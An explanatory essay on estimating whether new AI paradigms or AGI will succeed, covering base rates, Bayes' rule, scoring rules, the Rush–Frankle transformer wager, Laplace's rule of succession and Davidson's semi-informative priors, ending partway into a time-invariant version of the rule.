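# Estimating whether new AI paradigms will succeed: base rates, Laplace's rule and Cromwell's rule

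## The question and the probability needed to answer it

Nearly all of today's leading artificial intelligence systems use deep learning, a family of methods in which large networks of simple numerical units learn from data. Researchers regularly propose alternatives, and companies, governments and safety researchers would like to know how likely each one is to work, to replace what exists, or to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work. Forecasters have very little data for these estimates because serious attempts at a new approach are few and differ from one another, and many failures left no record. The methods they use come from probability theory and include Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that the next trial will succeed from the number of past successes and failures, and Cromwell's rule,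 which is to avoid assigning a probability of exactly zero or one to anything that logic does not settle.

Physicists faced a similar problem in 1939. Leo Szilard, who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, took the idea to Isidor Rabi, who took it to Enrico Fermi. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (If Anyone Builds It), a page on the companion site to a book about AI risk, retells the exchange. Fermi replied "Nuts!", which he explained meant a remote possibility. When Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said 10 percent. Rabi objected that 10 percent is not remote if people may die of it. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would happen. They worked together at Columbia University in 1939–40 to find out whether a chain reaction was feasible,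 and afterwards on building the first reactor, which ran in December 1942 (Byers 2002, *Fermi and Szilard*).

The reactor's success did not prove Fermi's 10 percent estimate wrong, because things with a 10 percent chance happen one time in ten, and a single outcome cannot show whether an estimate was good. But the number was more useful than the phrase because Rabi could disagree with it.

### Degrees of belief and how to score them

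A probability of this kind is a degree of belief, because nobody can rerun the history of physics or of AI many times and count the outcomes. A person who puts the probability at 10 percent would pay up to ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Forecasters still base the number on evidence, and they usually start with a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in comparable past cases. The cases they pick as comparable are the reference class. Suppose researchers proposed 40 rivals to a dominant design and 2 of them replaced it. The base rate is 5 percent. If only 10 of the 40, including both winners, were ever tested at full size, those 10 are the better reference class for a proposal that has already reached that stage, and the base rate is 20 percent. Both rates are correct for their reference classes, and much of the disagreement over base rates is about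 which cases to include.

New evidence moves the number by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds (a probability p corresponds to odds of p to 1 − p):

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability of a claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterward. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For example, a new design might have a 10 percent prior of matching the best existing models at full size, or odds of 1 to 9. A small version then passes a test. If 80 percent of designs that eventually succeed pass such a test, and 20 percent of those that eventually fail also pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13 or about 31 percent. The test result roughly triples the estimate, but failure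 is still more than twice as likely as success.

Once the outcome is known, two formulas turn a forecast into a penalty. Write p for the forecast probability of an event, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

log score = −ln(the probability that the forecast gave to what happened)

Lower is better on both scores. Fermi's 10 percent gets 0.81 on the Brier score and 2.30 on the log score; had the chain reaction proved impossible, it would have got 0.01 and 0.11. An answer of 50 percent would have got 0.25 and 0.69 either way. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty on both scores by reporting the probability they believe. A person who believes q but reports p expects a Brier score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², whose slope in p is 2(p − q), so the expected penalty is smallest when p = q. A similar calculation gives the same answer for the log score.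 The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the log penalty grows without limit as the probability given to what happened approaches zero. Over many forecasts, the scores also reflect calibration, the match between stated probabilities and outcomes. About one in ten of the events to which a calibrated forecaster gives 10 percent should happen.

### What counts as a paradigm

This arithmetic is useful only once the event is defined, and "a new AI paradigm succeeds" has no obvious definition. A paradigm can be defined as a family of methods that determines how most researchers in a field build their systems, but that leaves open how broad the family should be. The broadest candidate is neural networks, as opposed to programs that follow hand-written rules. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers on large amounts of data, is narrower. It took over much of the field after the success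 of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, in 2012. The transformer, a deep learning network design from 2017, is narrower still. Its central operation, attention, compares each piece of a text (a token) with the other tokens to determine which ones matter. Most current large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text and are then trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks, are transformers. Reasoning training, which became prominent with OpenAI's o1 model in September 2024, is a different kind of change. It uses reward signals to teach a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers, and it can leave the network design unchanged.

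Scholars disagree about where one AI paradigm ends and another begins. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) argue in *The Transformer Paradigm* that the transformer is a new paradigm in a limited version of the historian Thomas Kuhn's sense, a model solution that attracts a community and leaves it plenty of problems to work on. Their reason is that an ordinary network applies transformations fixed by training, whereas a transformer also constructs new ones from its input text. They accept that this change happened within deep learning and that some earlier networks also generated their own weights, so the boundary is less sharp than the word "paradigm" suggests.

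Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, divide AI since 1943 into five eras, with boundaries in 1956, 1986, 2012 and 2017. Within the current era they mark further breaks at GPT-3 in June 2020, ChatGPT in November 2022 and o1 in September 2024. The ChatGPT break marks mass adoption by consumers rather than a new method. The base rate depends on whether a forecaster counts new eras or the breaks within them. Four boundaries in 83 years is about one every 21 years, while three breaks in the nine years since 2017 is one every three years. A forecaster who estimates the probability of "a new paradigm by 2030" without specifying which kind of change counts could defend either rate.

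### From "it works" to AGI by a date

Success also has levels, and people conflate them. The weakest claim is that an approach works at all, meaning that it does what its inventors intended somewhere, usually in a small demonstration. Some substitutes for attention had trouble reaching even this level at first. Attention's computation grows with the square of the text's length, so around 2020 several groups tried approximations, known as linear attention, whose computation grows only in proportion to length. In a talk on rivals to the transformer that Latent Space (2024) published, the researcher Dan Fu recalled that the quality was poor and that the programs could run slower in practice than standard attention.

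Whether a design works at large scale is a separate question. One of the designs featured alongside that talk, JRT-RNN, reached 99 percent of a transformer's quality with 360 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and 96 percent with 1.3 billion. Two results are too few to establish a trend, and the amount of training text also differed. Still, the largest open models now have trillions of parameters, so applying such results to them means extrapolating across about three orders of magnitude.

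An approach can also work at scale without displacing existing ones. Verdict's *Could Sparse Attention become the future of generative AI?* describes Subquadratic, a small Miami company that announced in 2026 that it had overcome the transformer's cost bottleneck. An outside evaluation by the data firm Appen supported some of its claims, including near-perfect retrieval from texts of 12 million tokens. But the company conceded that it had not trained its model from scratch, and a former OpenAI researcher thought the model was almost surely adapted from an existing open one. If so, the method may be useful but still depend on the kind of model it was supposed to replace.

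Beyond displacement lie the claim that the approach leads to AGI, which does not follow from its becoming standard, and the claim that it does so by a stated date. A chain of conditional probabilities joins all five. Writing W for works, S for works at scale, D for displaces, A for leads to AGI and T for in time:

P(all five) = P(W) × P(S | W) × P(D | W, S) × P(A | W, S, D) × P(T | W, S, D, A)

The bar means "given that". With invented but not outlandish numbers:

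| Claim | Chance, given the claims above it | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| It works at all | 50% | 50% |
| It works at large scale | 40% | 20% |
| It displaces the current approach | 25% | 5% |
| It leads to AGI | 30% | 1.5% |
| It does so by the date | 50% | 0.75% |

Two people who agree on every row could report "fifty-fifty" and "under one percent" and believe that they were in a deep dispute.

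Each factor in the chain assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Before any results are in, the forecaster in the table gives displacement a 5 percent chance overall. It is easy to enter that 5 percent in the third row by mistake, where 25 percent belongs. Doing so double-counts the doubt about whether the approach works and makes every later figure five times too low. The chain also leaves out other routes to AGI. An approach might contribute as one component of a system that mostly uses older methods, without displacing them. If that has a 5 percent chance given success at scale but no displacement, and the same even chance of meeting the date, it adds 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.05 × 0.5, or nearly 0.4 percentage points. This raises the total by half, to about 1.1 percent.

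### A worked case: the Rush and Frankle wager

In 2022 two computer scientists, Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Jonathan Frankle of Harvard, made a public bet on whether transformers would be displaced by a set date. According to the text reproduced in Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, the proposition is that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the state of the art in most benchmarked language tasks. Frankle took Yes and Rush took No. The outcome doesn't depend on AGI or on most changes in training methods. Even if reasoning training transformed the field, Frankle would still win as long as the underlying network stayed transformer-like.

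When Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, asked about the bet that October, Rush said it was inspired by S4, one of a family of designs called state space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. Rush had also prepared a talk on what had changed about transformers in five years, and had concluded that nothing important in the core design had. But training a very large model means planning years ahead, which makes builders cautious, and chip makers adapt their hardware to the design that already works, which raises the cost of trying another. Rush therefore saw the bet as partly about the sociology of science, and guessed that No, Rush's own side, would lose even if a better architecture existed. In terms of the chain, Rush thought P(D | W, S) was low.

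Forecasters have since estimated the probability, and their estimates differ. On the forecasting site Metaculus, which aggregates predictions without a market, the question written by will_aldred and elifland stood at 72 percent with 13 forecasters, and later at 90 percent with 16. By October 2025, Metaculus' *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024) showed 98 percent with 19. On Manifold, where people trade in play money, the wager stood at 64 percent in April 2026, 34 points lower on what looks like the same question.

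Hybrids are the obvious candidates for models that are no longer transformers. They interleave different mechanisms in one network, such as attention layers and layers that keep a compressed running state. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) classified 58 publicly documented model releases and found no hybrids among the 6 from 2022–23, 9 among the 25 from 2024–25, and 17 among the 27 from 2026 up to late September. The sample is hand-picked, and some of the hybrids only mix two kinds of attention, so they are clearly still transformers. The harder cases appear in the paper's comparison of eleven high-performing open models. In five of them, including Moonshot AI's 2.8-trillion-parameter *Kimi K3* (2026), roughly three in four layers keep a running state. Yet all eleven keep some way of looking back at individual tokens, which is the most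 distinctive feature of a transformer.

Whether Kimi K3 is "Transformer-like" depends on the definition. The rules of Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* require attention to do most of the mixing between tokens but count linear attention, so K3 would probably qualify. But Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* treats a significant fusion of a transformer with other components as a meaningfully different architecture, and K3 looks like such a fusion. The paper *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) also uses "attention" broadly, applying it for simplicity even to Mamba-2, a state space model. A Manifold trader who asked Rush about mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, reported that they count as transformers if the experts are transformers, which suggests that the judging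 would be fairly generous.

A rough calculation shows how far this could go. Suppose that the leading models on 1 January resemble the eleven open ones, so that there is a 45 percent chance that the winner relies mostly on running-state layers, a 53 percent chance that it is an uncontroversial transformer, and a 2 percent chance that it is something else entirely. Let r be the probability that the judges accept a running-state hybrid as transformer-like. Then

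P(Yes) = 0.53 + 0.45r

With r = 1 this gives 98 percent, the Metaculus figure. To reach 64 percent, r would have to be about 0.24, which is hard to reconcile with the word "like" and with Rush's reported answer. An r of 0.9 gives about 94 percent and an r of 0.7 about 85 percent, so doubts over hybrids plausibly account for between 4 and 14 points of the 34-point gap. Judging by the titles alone, the wager should have the higher probability, because its "Transformer-like" is looser than Metaculus's "transformer models".

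The six months between the readings do not explain much either. The chance of Yes should rise as time passes without a displacement, and the Manifold price did rise, from an earlier 56 percent. One Manifold trader gave up a No position because they expected research to turn from new architectures to better reinforcement learning. Only the spread of hybrids in 2026 would have justified a fall.

That leaves thin trading, which probably explains most of the gap. At the earlier reading, Manifold listed 126 participants and about 23,000 units of play money. When the price was 64 percent, it listed 129 participants and about 25,000 units. A handful of trades can move such a price by eight points. A trader who believed the probability was 98 percent could expect to make 53 percent in nine months by buying at 64. Nobody pushed the price up, which suggests that play money is a weak incentive. Manifold's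 prices are also inconsistent with each other. Its *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* stood at 15 percent, which implies an 85 percent chance that transformers stay dominant for a further year and across several fields. Its *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, which uses a strict definition and a single judge, stood at 63 percent. Those two markets had 6 and 10 participants. Metaculus has only 19 forecasters, but its figure is closer to the evidence.

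None of the wordings deals with the fact that the models at the top of the rankings are closed. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a widely used index of model ability. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists that month's flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as closed-weight, so outsiders cannot inspect their architectures. Kimi K3, whose design is public, trailed the best closed models by Moonshot AI's own account when it came out in July. The wager may therefore depend on what people assume about undisclosed architectures, and assuming they are transformers favours Frankle.

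When the bet is settled, the 98 percent forecast will receive a Brier penalty of 0.0004 if Yes wins and 0.96 if No wins. The 64 percent forecast will receive 0.13 or 0.41. On this score, reporting 98 percent is the better choice for anyone who puts the chance of Yes above 81 percent. The break-even point on the log score is higher, at about 87 percent, because it penalizes confident errors more heavily. The estimate of 94 percent is above both thresholds, while 85 percent is above only the Brier threshold.

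Better wording would have removed most of the difficulty. The proposition could have required that more than half of the layers that mix information between tokens use the 2017 form of attention or a close variant. K2-Horizon, another of the eleven open models, would pass that test, and Kimi K3 would fail it. The proposition also needs rules for undisclosed designs and near-ties. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* stated in advance that a result too close to call would count as Yes, because no rival would then have clearly surpassed the transformer.

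## Laplace's rule of succession applied to repeated failure

No rival has clearly displaced the transformer in the nine years since 2017, and nobody has built AGI in the seventy years since AI became a field of research. The base rate of success is zero in both cases, but even seventy years of failure is weak evidence that success will never come. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a formula, the rule of succession, that gives an event some probability even if it has never happened. After s successes in n trials, the rule puts the probability of success on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no successes this is 1/(n + 2), so if each year counts as a trial, the transformer has a 1 in 11 chance of being displaced in the tenth year.

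### Deriving the rule

Laplace's example was the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past n days. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) traces the question to David Hume and notes that Bayes, Price and Buffon had all given slightly different answers before Laplace wrote about it in 1774.

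The derivation needs two assumptions. One is that every trial has the same chance of success, p, and that the trials are independent of each other given p. The other is that the observer, who does not know p, starts with a uniform prior, on which p is as likely to lie between 0 and 0.01 as between 0.50 and 0.51. For any particular p, the probability of a given sequence of s successes and n − s failures is p^s (1 − p)^(n−s). The uniform prior multiplies every value of p by the same constant, so by Bayes' rule the posterior density is proportional to this same expression. The probability that the next trial succeeds is the average of p over the posterior:

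P(next succeeds) = ∫ p^(s+1) (1 − p)^(n−s) dp ÷ ∫ p^s (1 − p)^(n−s) dp

Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and for whole numbers a and b, ∫ p^a (1 − p)^b dp = a! b!/(a + b + 1)!. Their ratio simplifies to (s + 1)/(n + 2). This is the fraction of successes in the record after adding one extra success and one extra failure. The two extra observations hardly change the estimate when there are plenty of data. In the earlier example, the estimate from 2 successes among 40 rival designs becomes 3/42, or 7 percent instead of 5.

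Laplace dated the beginning of history to 5,000 years before his time. That makes 1,826,213 sunrises, so the rule gives a probability of 1,826,214/1,826,215 for the next one. Many readers found this absurd and blamed the rule. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends it, arguing that it follows directly from its assumptions and that the critics ignored the explanation Laplace gave with the number. He had added that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident. The rule is meant for someone who has only the record, and most of the trouble with using it on AGI arises because forecasters know more than that.

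Forecasters usually want the chance of success within several years, and this has a simple form too. Represent p by a random point between 0 and 1, represent each trial by another random point, and count a trial as a success if its point falls below p. All of the first n trials fail exactly when p is the lowest of n + 1 points. Each point is equally likely to be the lowest, so the probability is 1/(n + 1). By the same argument, the probability that the first n + m trials all fail is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance of no success in the next m trials, after n failures:

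P(no success in next m | n failures) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

This probability is one half when m = n + 1, so a run of n failures has an even chance of lasting about as long again. This is a discrete analogue of Lindy's law.

If AI research began with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and each year counts as a trial, there had been 64 failures to produce AGI by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule then gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021. The chance of 16 more failures, through the end of 2036, is 65/81, so the chance of AGI by then is 16/81, or about 20 percent. Compounding 1/66 over 16 years as if it were constant would give nearly 22 percent, which is too high because each further failure would lower the estimate for the next year.

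### Beta priors

A uniform prior is one member of a family, the beta distributions, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). The numbers a and b behave like successes and failures that the forecaster has imagined in advance, and for this reason people call them virtual successes and virtual failures. Before any trial, the probability of success is a/(a + b). After n failures and no successes it is

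a/(a + b + n)

Statisticians have proposed several choices of a and b for someone who claims to know nothing about p. They agree that success and failure should start out symmetrical, and disagree a good deal about what to believe after a run of failures:

| Prior | a and b | First trial | After 1 failure | After 10 | After 66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace (uniform) | 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 1/68 |
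| Jeffreys | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/22 | 1/134 |
| Haldane | 0 and 0 | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jeffreys's prior puts more weight near 0 and 1 than Laplace's does, on the view that many things are either nearly certain or nearly impossible. Failures therefore count for more, and after a long run of them the estimate is about half of Laplace's. Using it lowers the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 20 percent to 11 percent. Haldane's prior puts so much weight at the two ends that a single failure moves all of it to p = 0, though strictly there is no proper posterior, because the density no longer has a finite total. In effect it returns the plain base rate, which is zero for something that has never happened, so it cannot be used in that case. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) recounts that Jeffreys also suggested reserving a share of the prior for p = 0 and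 p = 1, which is one way to allow for an approach that may be impossible.

### The critique and the repair

Every prior in the table that assigns a probability to success on the first trial assigns one half. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, regards this as the main problem with applying Laplace's rule to AGI. On a uniform prior, the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 should have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance (10/11) of arriving within ten years. Jeffreys's prior still gives 82 percent for the decade. But ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, and people already knew this at the time. A forecast that starts too high stays too high after the failures come in, because only those failures lower the probability. Davidson compares this to guessing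 that a month-old building will stand for about one more month, when we already know that most buildings last longer.

The unit of time is also arbitrary. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI in the first decade falls from 91 percent to 83 percent. If it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99 percent. The choice of unit matters less as the record grows. From the end of 2020, counting in months gives a 20.0 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and counting in years gives 19.8 percent. The choice matters most for young approaches, which are the ones forecasters of new paradigms need to assess. If a method was proposed six months ago and has not worked yet, its chance of working within the next year, based only on its age and lack of success, is 50 percent if a trial is half a year, 57 percent if it is a quarter, 63 percent if it is a month and 66 percent if it is a day.

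The remaining difficulty is deciding when serious attempts began, because earlier failures do not count. Starting the count in 2000, roughly when computers comparable to the brain became affordable, leaves only 20 failures by 2020 and raises the chance of AGI by 2036 to 16/37, or 43 percent. Starting it in 1800, with the industrial revolution, lowers the chance to 7 percent.

Davidson's repair is to choose the first-trial probability instead of accepting one half. Call it 1/M. Keeping one virtual success and setting the number of virtual failures to M − 1 gives, after N failures,

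P(next succeeds) = 1/(N + M)

P(no success in next m) = (N + M − 1)/(N + M − 1 + m)

Laplace's rule is the case M = 2. Some sources use N + M + 2 as the denominator, but that version cannot be exact, because at N = 0 it gives 1/(M + 2) instead of the correct 1/M.

By the end of 2022, AI research had gone 66 years without producing AGI. Laplace's rule (M = 2) then gives a 1/68 chance of success in the following year, or 1.5 percent. With M = 50 the chance is 1/116, or 0.9 percent, and with M = 300 it is 1/366, or 0.3 percent. Over the following ten years, the chances are 13, 8 and 2.7 percent respectively. Raising M has the same effect as adding failures to the record, so using M = 300 instead of M = 2 is equivalent to adding 298 years in which nobody built AGI.

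The record of failure is evidence for the modified rule with M = 300 over Laplace's rule. The probability of 64 straight failures is 1/65 under Laplace's rule and 299/363 under the modified rule. A forecaster who gave the two rules equal weight in 1956 and updated by Bayes' rule would have reduced the weight on Laplace's rule from 50 percent to under 2 percent by 2020.

The repair also stops the choice of time unit from affecting the estimate, provided the forecaster picks M to match a belief about a fixed period. Someone who thinks there is an even chance of success within 299 years uses M = 300 for yearly trials and M = 3,589 for monthly ones, and gets a 4.2 percent chance of AGI by 2036 either way. The forecaster must still judge which start date to use, but that choice affects the estimate less. With M = 300, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises the 2036 figure only from 4.2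 to 4.8 percent.

The drawback is that the forecaster has to use prior knowledge to choose M. *A Natural Law of Succession* notes that critics have accused Laplace's rule of giving novel events both too much and too little probability, and asks what induction is worth if it needs prior knowledge to get started. The formula 1/(N + M) partly answers this question. When N is much larger than M, the estimate is close to 1/N and M hardly matters, but when N is much smaller, the estimate is close to 1/M and the record hardly matters. AGI research, with N around 70 and M plausibly in the hundreds, is nearer to the second case. Any recent approach has a much smaller N, so its estimate depends almost entirely on M.

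The transformer is in between. The timeline by Baciak and colleagues described earlier has four boundaries between eras in the 74 years from 1943 to 2017, or one every 18.5 years. If M = 18.5, nine years without a new era bring the annual chance to 1/27.5, or 3.6 percent, compared with 9 percent from Laplace's rule. Even this lets the nine quiet years count for too much, since the rate rests on four past cases and not on one imaginary one. With v virtual successes, the general formula is

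P(next succeeds) = 1/(M + N/v)

and v = 4 gives 1/20.75, or 4.8 percent. This is the same as 4/83, the plain base rate over the whole period. More virtual successes mean a firmer starting belief, which a run of failures moves more slowly.

### The 2021 estimate for AGI

Davidson used the repaired rule to make a full forecast, asking what someone could reasonably have believed in 2021 after going into isolation in 1956 and receiving only yearly updates on the effort going into AI and on whether AGI existed yet. AGI meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The result is a prior, called "semi-informative" because it uses general knowledge about technology but deliberately excludes what AI systems could do. Davidson expected readers to adjust it for other evidence.

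The model has four inputs: the first-trial probability, the number of virtual successes, the start date and the definition of a trial. The first-trial probability turned out to matter most. To choose it, Davidson looked at four reference classes and asked what each would imply for a year of AI research:

| Reference class | Reasoning | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300, optimistic 1/50 |
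| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Of about ten, fewer than half of one should arrive per decade | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history, with allowance for faster recent progress | Below 1/130 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | Share of open conjectures solved each year | About 1/170 |

Davidson gave the most weight to the first row and the least to the last, which had the best data but resembled AGI least. The eleven technologies in the first row are a flawed sample because all of them succeeded. The sample leaves out fields where a century of work produced nothing, and this survivorship bias makes success look more likely and faster than it was. The cautious figure of 1/300 is meant to correct for this. It implies a 25 percent chance of success in the first hundred years of effort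 and a 50 percent chance within 299 years.

Davidson chose a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300, but called all of the arguments fairly weak and accepted that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. With yearly trials from 1956 and one virtual success, the range gives a probability of AGI by 2036 between 1.5 and 8.9 percent, and the central value gives 16/379, or 4.2 percent.

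The other inputs moved this result less. Davidson preferred between half a virtual success and one, based on how much a run of failures should change the estimate. Starting from 1/100, a century of failure lowers the estimate to 1/1100 with a tenth of a virtual success, to 1/200 with one, and to 1/110 with ten. If the annual chance were 1/100, a century of failure would happen 37 percent of the time, so it is mildly surprising and should lower the estimate noticeably but not drastically. A very early start date has a large effect only if every year counts equally. Someone could argue that people have wanted to automate their work since 5000 BC, and seven thousand equally weighted failures lower the chance of AGI by 2036 to 0.2 percent. But a year in antiquity contained far less technological progress than a recent one. Weighting the years by progress, population or economic growth reduces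 the seven thousand trials to some 140 to 220 and raises the chance to about 3 percent.

Changing the definition of a trial had a larger effect. A calendar year counts as one trial however many people work on the problem, so Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total number of researcher-years spent on AI. He chose the first-trial probability so that both definitions would give the same forecasts for a field growing at about 4.3 percent a year, the rate at which American research as a whole had grown. AI research seemed to be growing at about 11 percent, so each year contained roughly two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. In round numbers, that is the equivalent of 160 yearly failures by 2020 and 40 more yearly trials by 2036, which gives a probability of 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8 percent. The estimate rises because the extra future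 trials raise it by more than the extra past failures lower it.

The last definition of a trial was a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone had used to train an AI system. To set the first-trial probability, Davidson had to convert between computation and research, and based a rough conversion on OpenAI's work on image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a given score 44-fold, or about five and a half halvings, while total researcher-years had perhaps doubled once. One doubling of research therefore seemed equivalent to about five doublings of computation. This gave a 7 percent chance of AGI by 2036 if the largest training run by then cost $100 million, and a 13 percent chance if it cost $100 billion.

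Davidson also tried anchors from biology. Under one, AGI had even odds of arriving by the time a training run used about 10^24 operations, as much computation as a human brain performs in 30 years. Under another, the even-odds point was about 10^41 operations, the total computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors, and trials were counted only from 10^21. The second anchor gave a higher probability, 17 percent compared with 12, despite its much more distant target, because the late start left almost no failures to lower the estimate. Averaging these and one other method gave an estimate of 15 percent for computation-based trials.

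The final step combined the versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible. A version that had made AGI by 2020 likely lost weight, for the same reason that Laplace's rule did above. Davidson did this for a pessimistic, a central and an optimistic set of inputs:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability (per year) | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on a late start date | None | 15% | 80% |
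| Initial weight: calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight: researcher-years | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight: computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight: AGI impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

Davidson says the weights came from intuition, so the range of 1 to 18 percent shows only how much the estimate varies across choices that seemed reasonable to one person. The range is not a confidence interval.

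Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model with diagrams and is much easier to follow than the original. However, it mistakenly gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4 percent. That figure is his calendar-year result for the probability of AGI by 2036, which he derives from a first-trial probability of 1/300. A first-trial probability of 4 percent would give 16/104, or 15 percent, by 2036.

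Davidson's most useful conclusion is that decades of failure to build AGI should greatly lower someone's estimate of its chances only if they initially expected quick success. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 64 failures lowered the annual chance only to 1/364, and with 1/1000, only to 1/1064. Someone who gives AGI a 1 percent chance by 2036 may be right, but the failures aren't what made their estimate so low. They must have started out thinking AGI would take many centuries, or have other evidence.

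### Whether AGI research has trials at all

Critics of the model object that AGI research has no meaningful first trial and no constant chance of success from one trial to the next. When Thomas Edison's laboratory tested thousands of plant fibres as filaments for a light bulb, each test was a separate attempt with a similar chance of working. But no inventor in ancient Greece could have made a light bulb, however many tried. The chance stayed near zero until batteries, vacuum pumps and a theory of electricity existed, after which success became hard to avoid. If AGI is like the light bulb in this respect, the failures of the 1950s are almost no evidence about the 2030s, and the probability of success in 1957 was effectively zero, even though the model makes 1957 the most likely year for it.

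Davidson accepts that the assumption is false but replies that the results do not depend on it. The trials generate a probability distribution over how long AGI will take, and a forecaster can judge that distribution directly. With M = 300, the distribution gives a 75 percent chance that AGI will take more than a century of work and a 50 percent chance that it will take more than 299 years. Someone who finds those numbers reasonable can use them without believing that AI research is a series of trials.

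To test the reply, Davidson built versions in which AGI requires several separate achievements. These make success very unlikely in the early years, as the critics want. With the chance of AGI in the first hundred years held at 25 percent, the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4.2 percent to 5.4 percent with two achievements and 6.9 percent with a hundred. A version in which the achievements must come in order agrees with the simple model to within a factor of about two after fifty years.

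This is a good defence against the charge that the simple model has the wrong structure, but it works only because the forecaster in these versions has no idea how many steps remain, and for all they know there is just one. The critics are right that a forecaster who knows the remaining steps should not estimate the chance of success by counting years. Suppose the forecaster knows that three independent problems remain, each unsolved since 1956. Even under Laplace's generous rule, the chance of solving all three by 2036 is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent, compared with 20 percent for one. Evidence that only one step remained, and that it was nearly complete, would raise the estimate just as strongly.

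The model also works poorly with deadlines. Suppose someone thinks AGI cannot arrive before training runs reach 10^20 operations and is 90 percent sure that it will arrive by 10^40. If they treat each tenfold increase as a trial and assume one virtual success, they must put more than half of the probability below 10^23. The distribution has a long tail, so leaving only 10 percent beyond 10^40 requires concentrating much of the rest near the start. Davidson recommends a different distribution in such cases, for example one that spreads the probability evenly over the tenfold increases.

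The years since 2021 show the problem with leaving out progress. If 2026 ends without AGI, the calendar-year version will count 70 failures, with ten trials left before the end of 2036. Its central estimate will then be 10/379, or 2.6 percent, down from 4.2. Davidson's combined estimate also falls, from 8 percent to 4.6, once the years to 2025 are added. AI improved enormously over this period, and hardly anyone who watched it would conclude that AGI by 2036 had become less likely. The drop is correct for the person in isolation, who learns only that another few years have passed, but anyone making a real forecast also knows that AI has improved.

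The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later argued, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, that Open Philanthropy's timelines in those years were bad and that they steered its funding. His example was a different forecast, by Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra, which put the median for AGI at around 2050. Davidson's prior would be far more open to the complaint if it were taken as a final answer, since even its high-end version gives only a 35 percent chance of AGI by 2100. Davidson presented it as a starting point and named evidence that should raise it, including surveys of experts and Cotra's own work. How far to move from that starting point depends on the strength of the evidence, which the rule of succession does not measure.

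## Estimating when the next paradigm will arrive

Laplace's rule requires dividing time into trials, and for a young approach the forecast depends heavily on whether a trial lasts a month or a year. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes this choice by treating time as continuous. If a region has had no earthquake for ten years, Laplace's rule with n trials per decade gives a chance of (n + 1)/(2n + 1) that the next decade will also have none. This chance falls from 2/3 with one trial per decade towards 1/2 as the trials get shorter.

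### The time-invariant rule

The continuous version replaces the chance of success per trial with a rate, λ, the average number of events per year. If λ is known, the chance of no event in t years is e^(−λt). If it is unknown, the forecaster needs a prior, and Sevilla and Erdil use the one that stays the same when the unit of time changes. Its density is proportional to 1/λ, which makes a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 events per year as likely as one between 0.1 and 1. After S events in T years, averaging e^(−λt) over the posterior gives

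P(no event in the next t years) = (T/(T + t))^S

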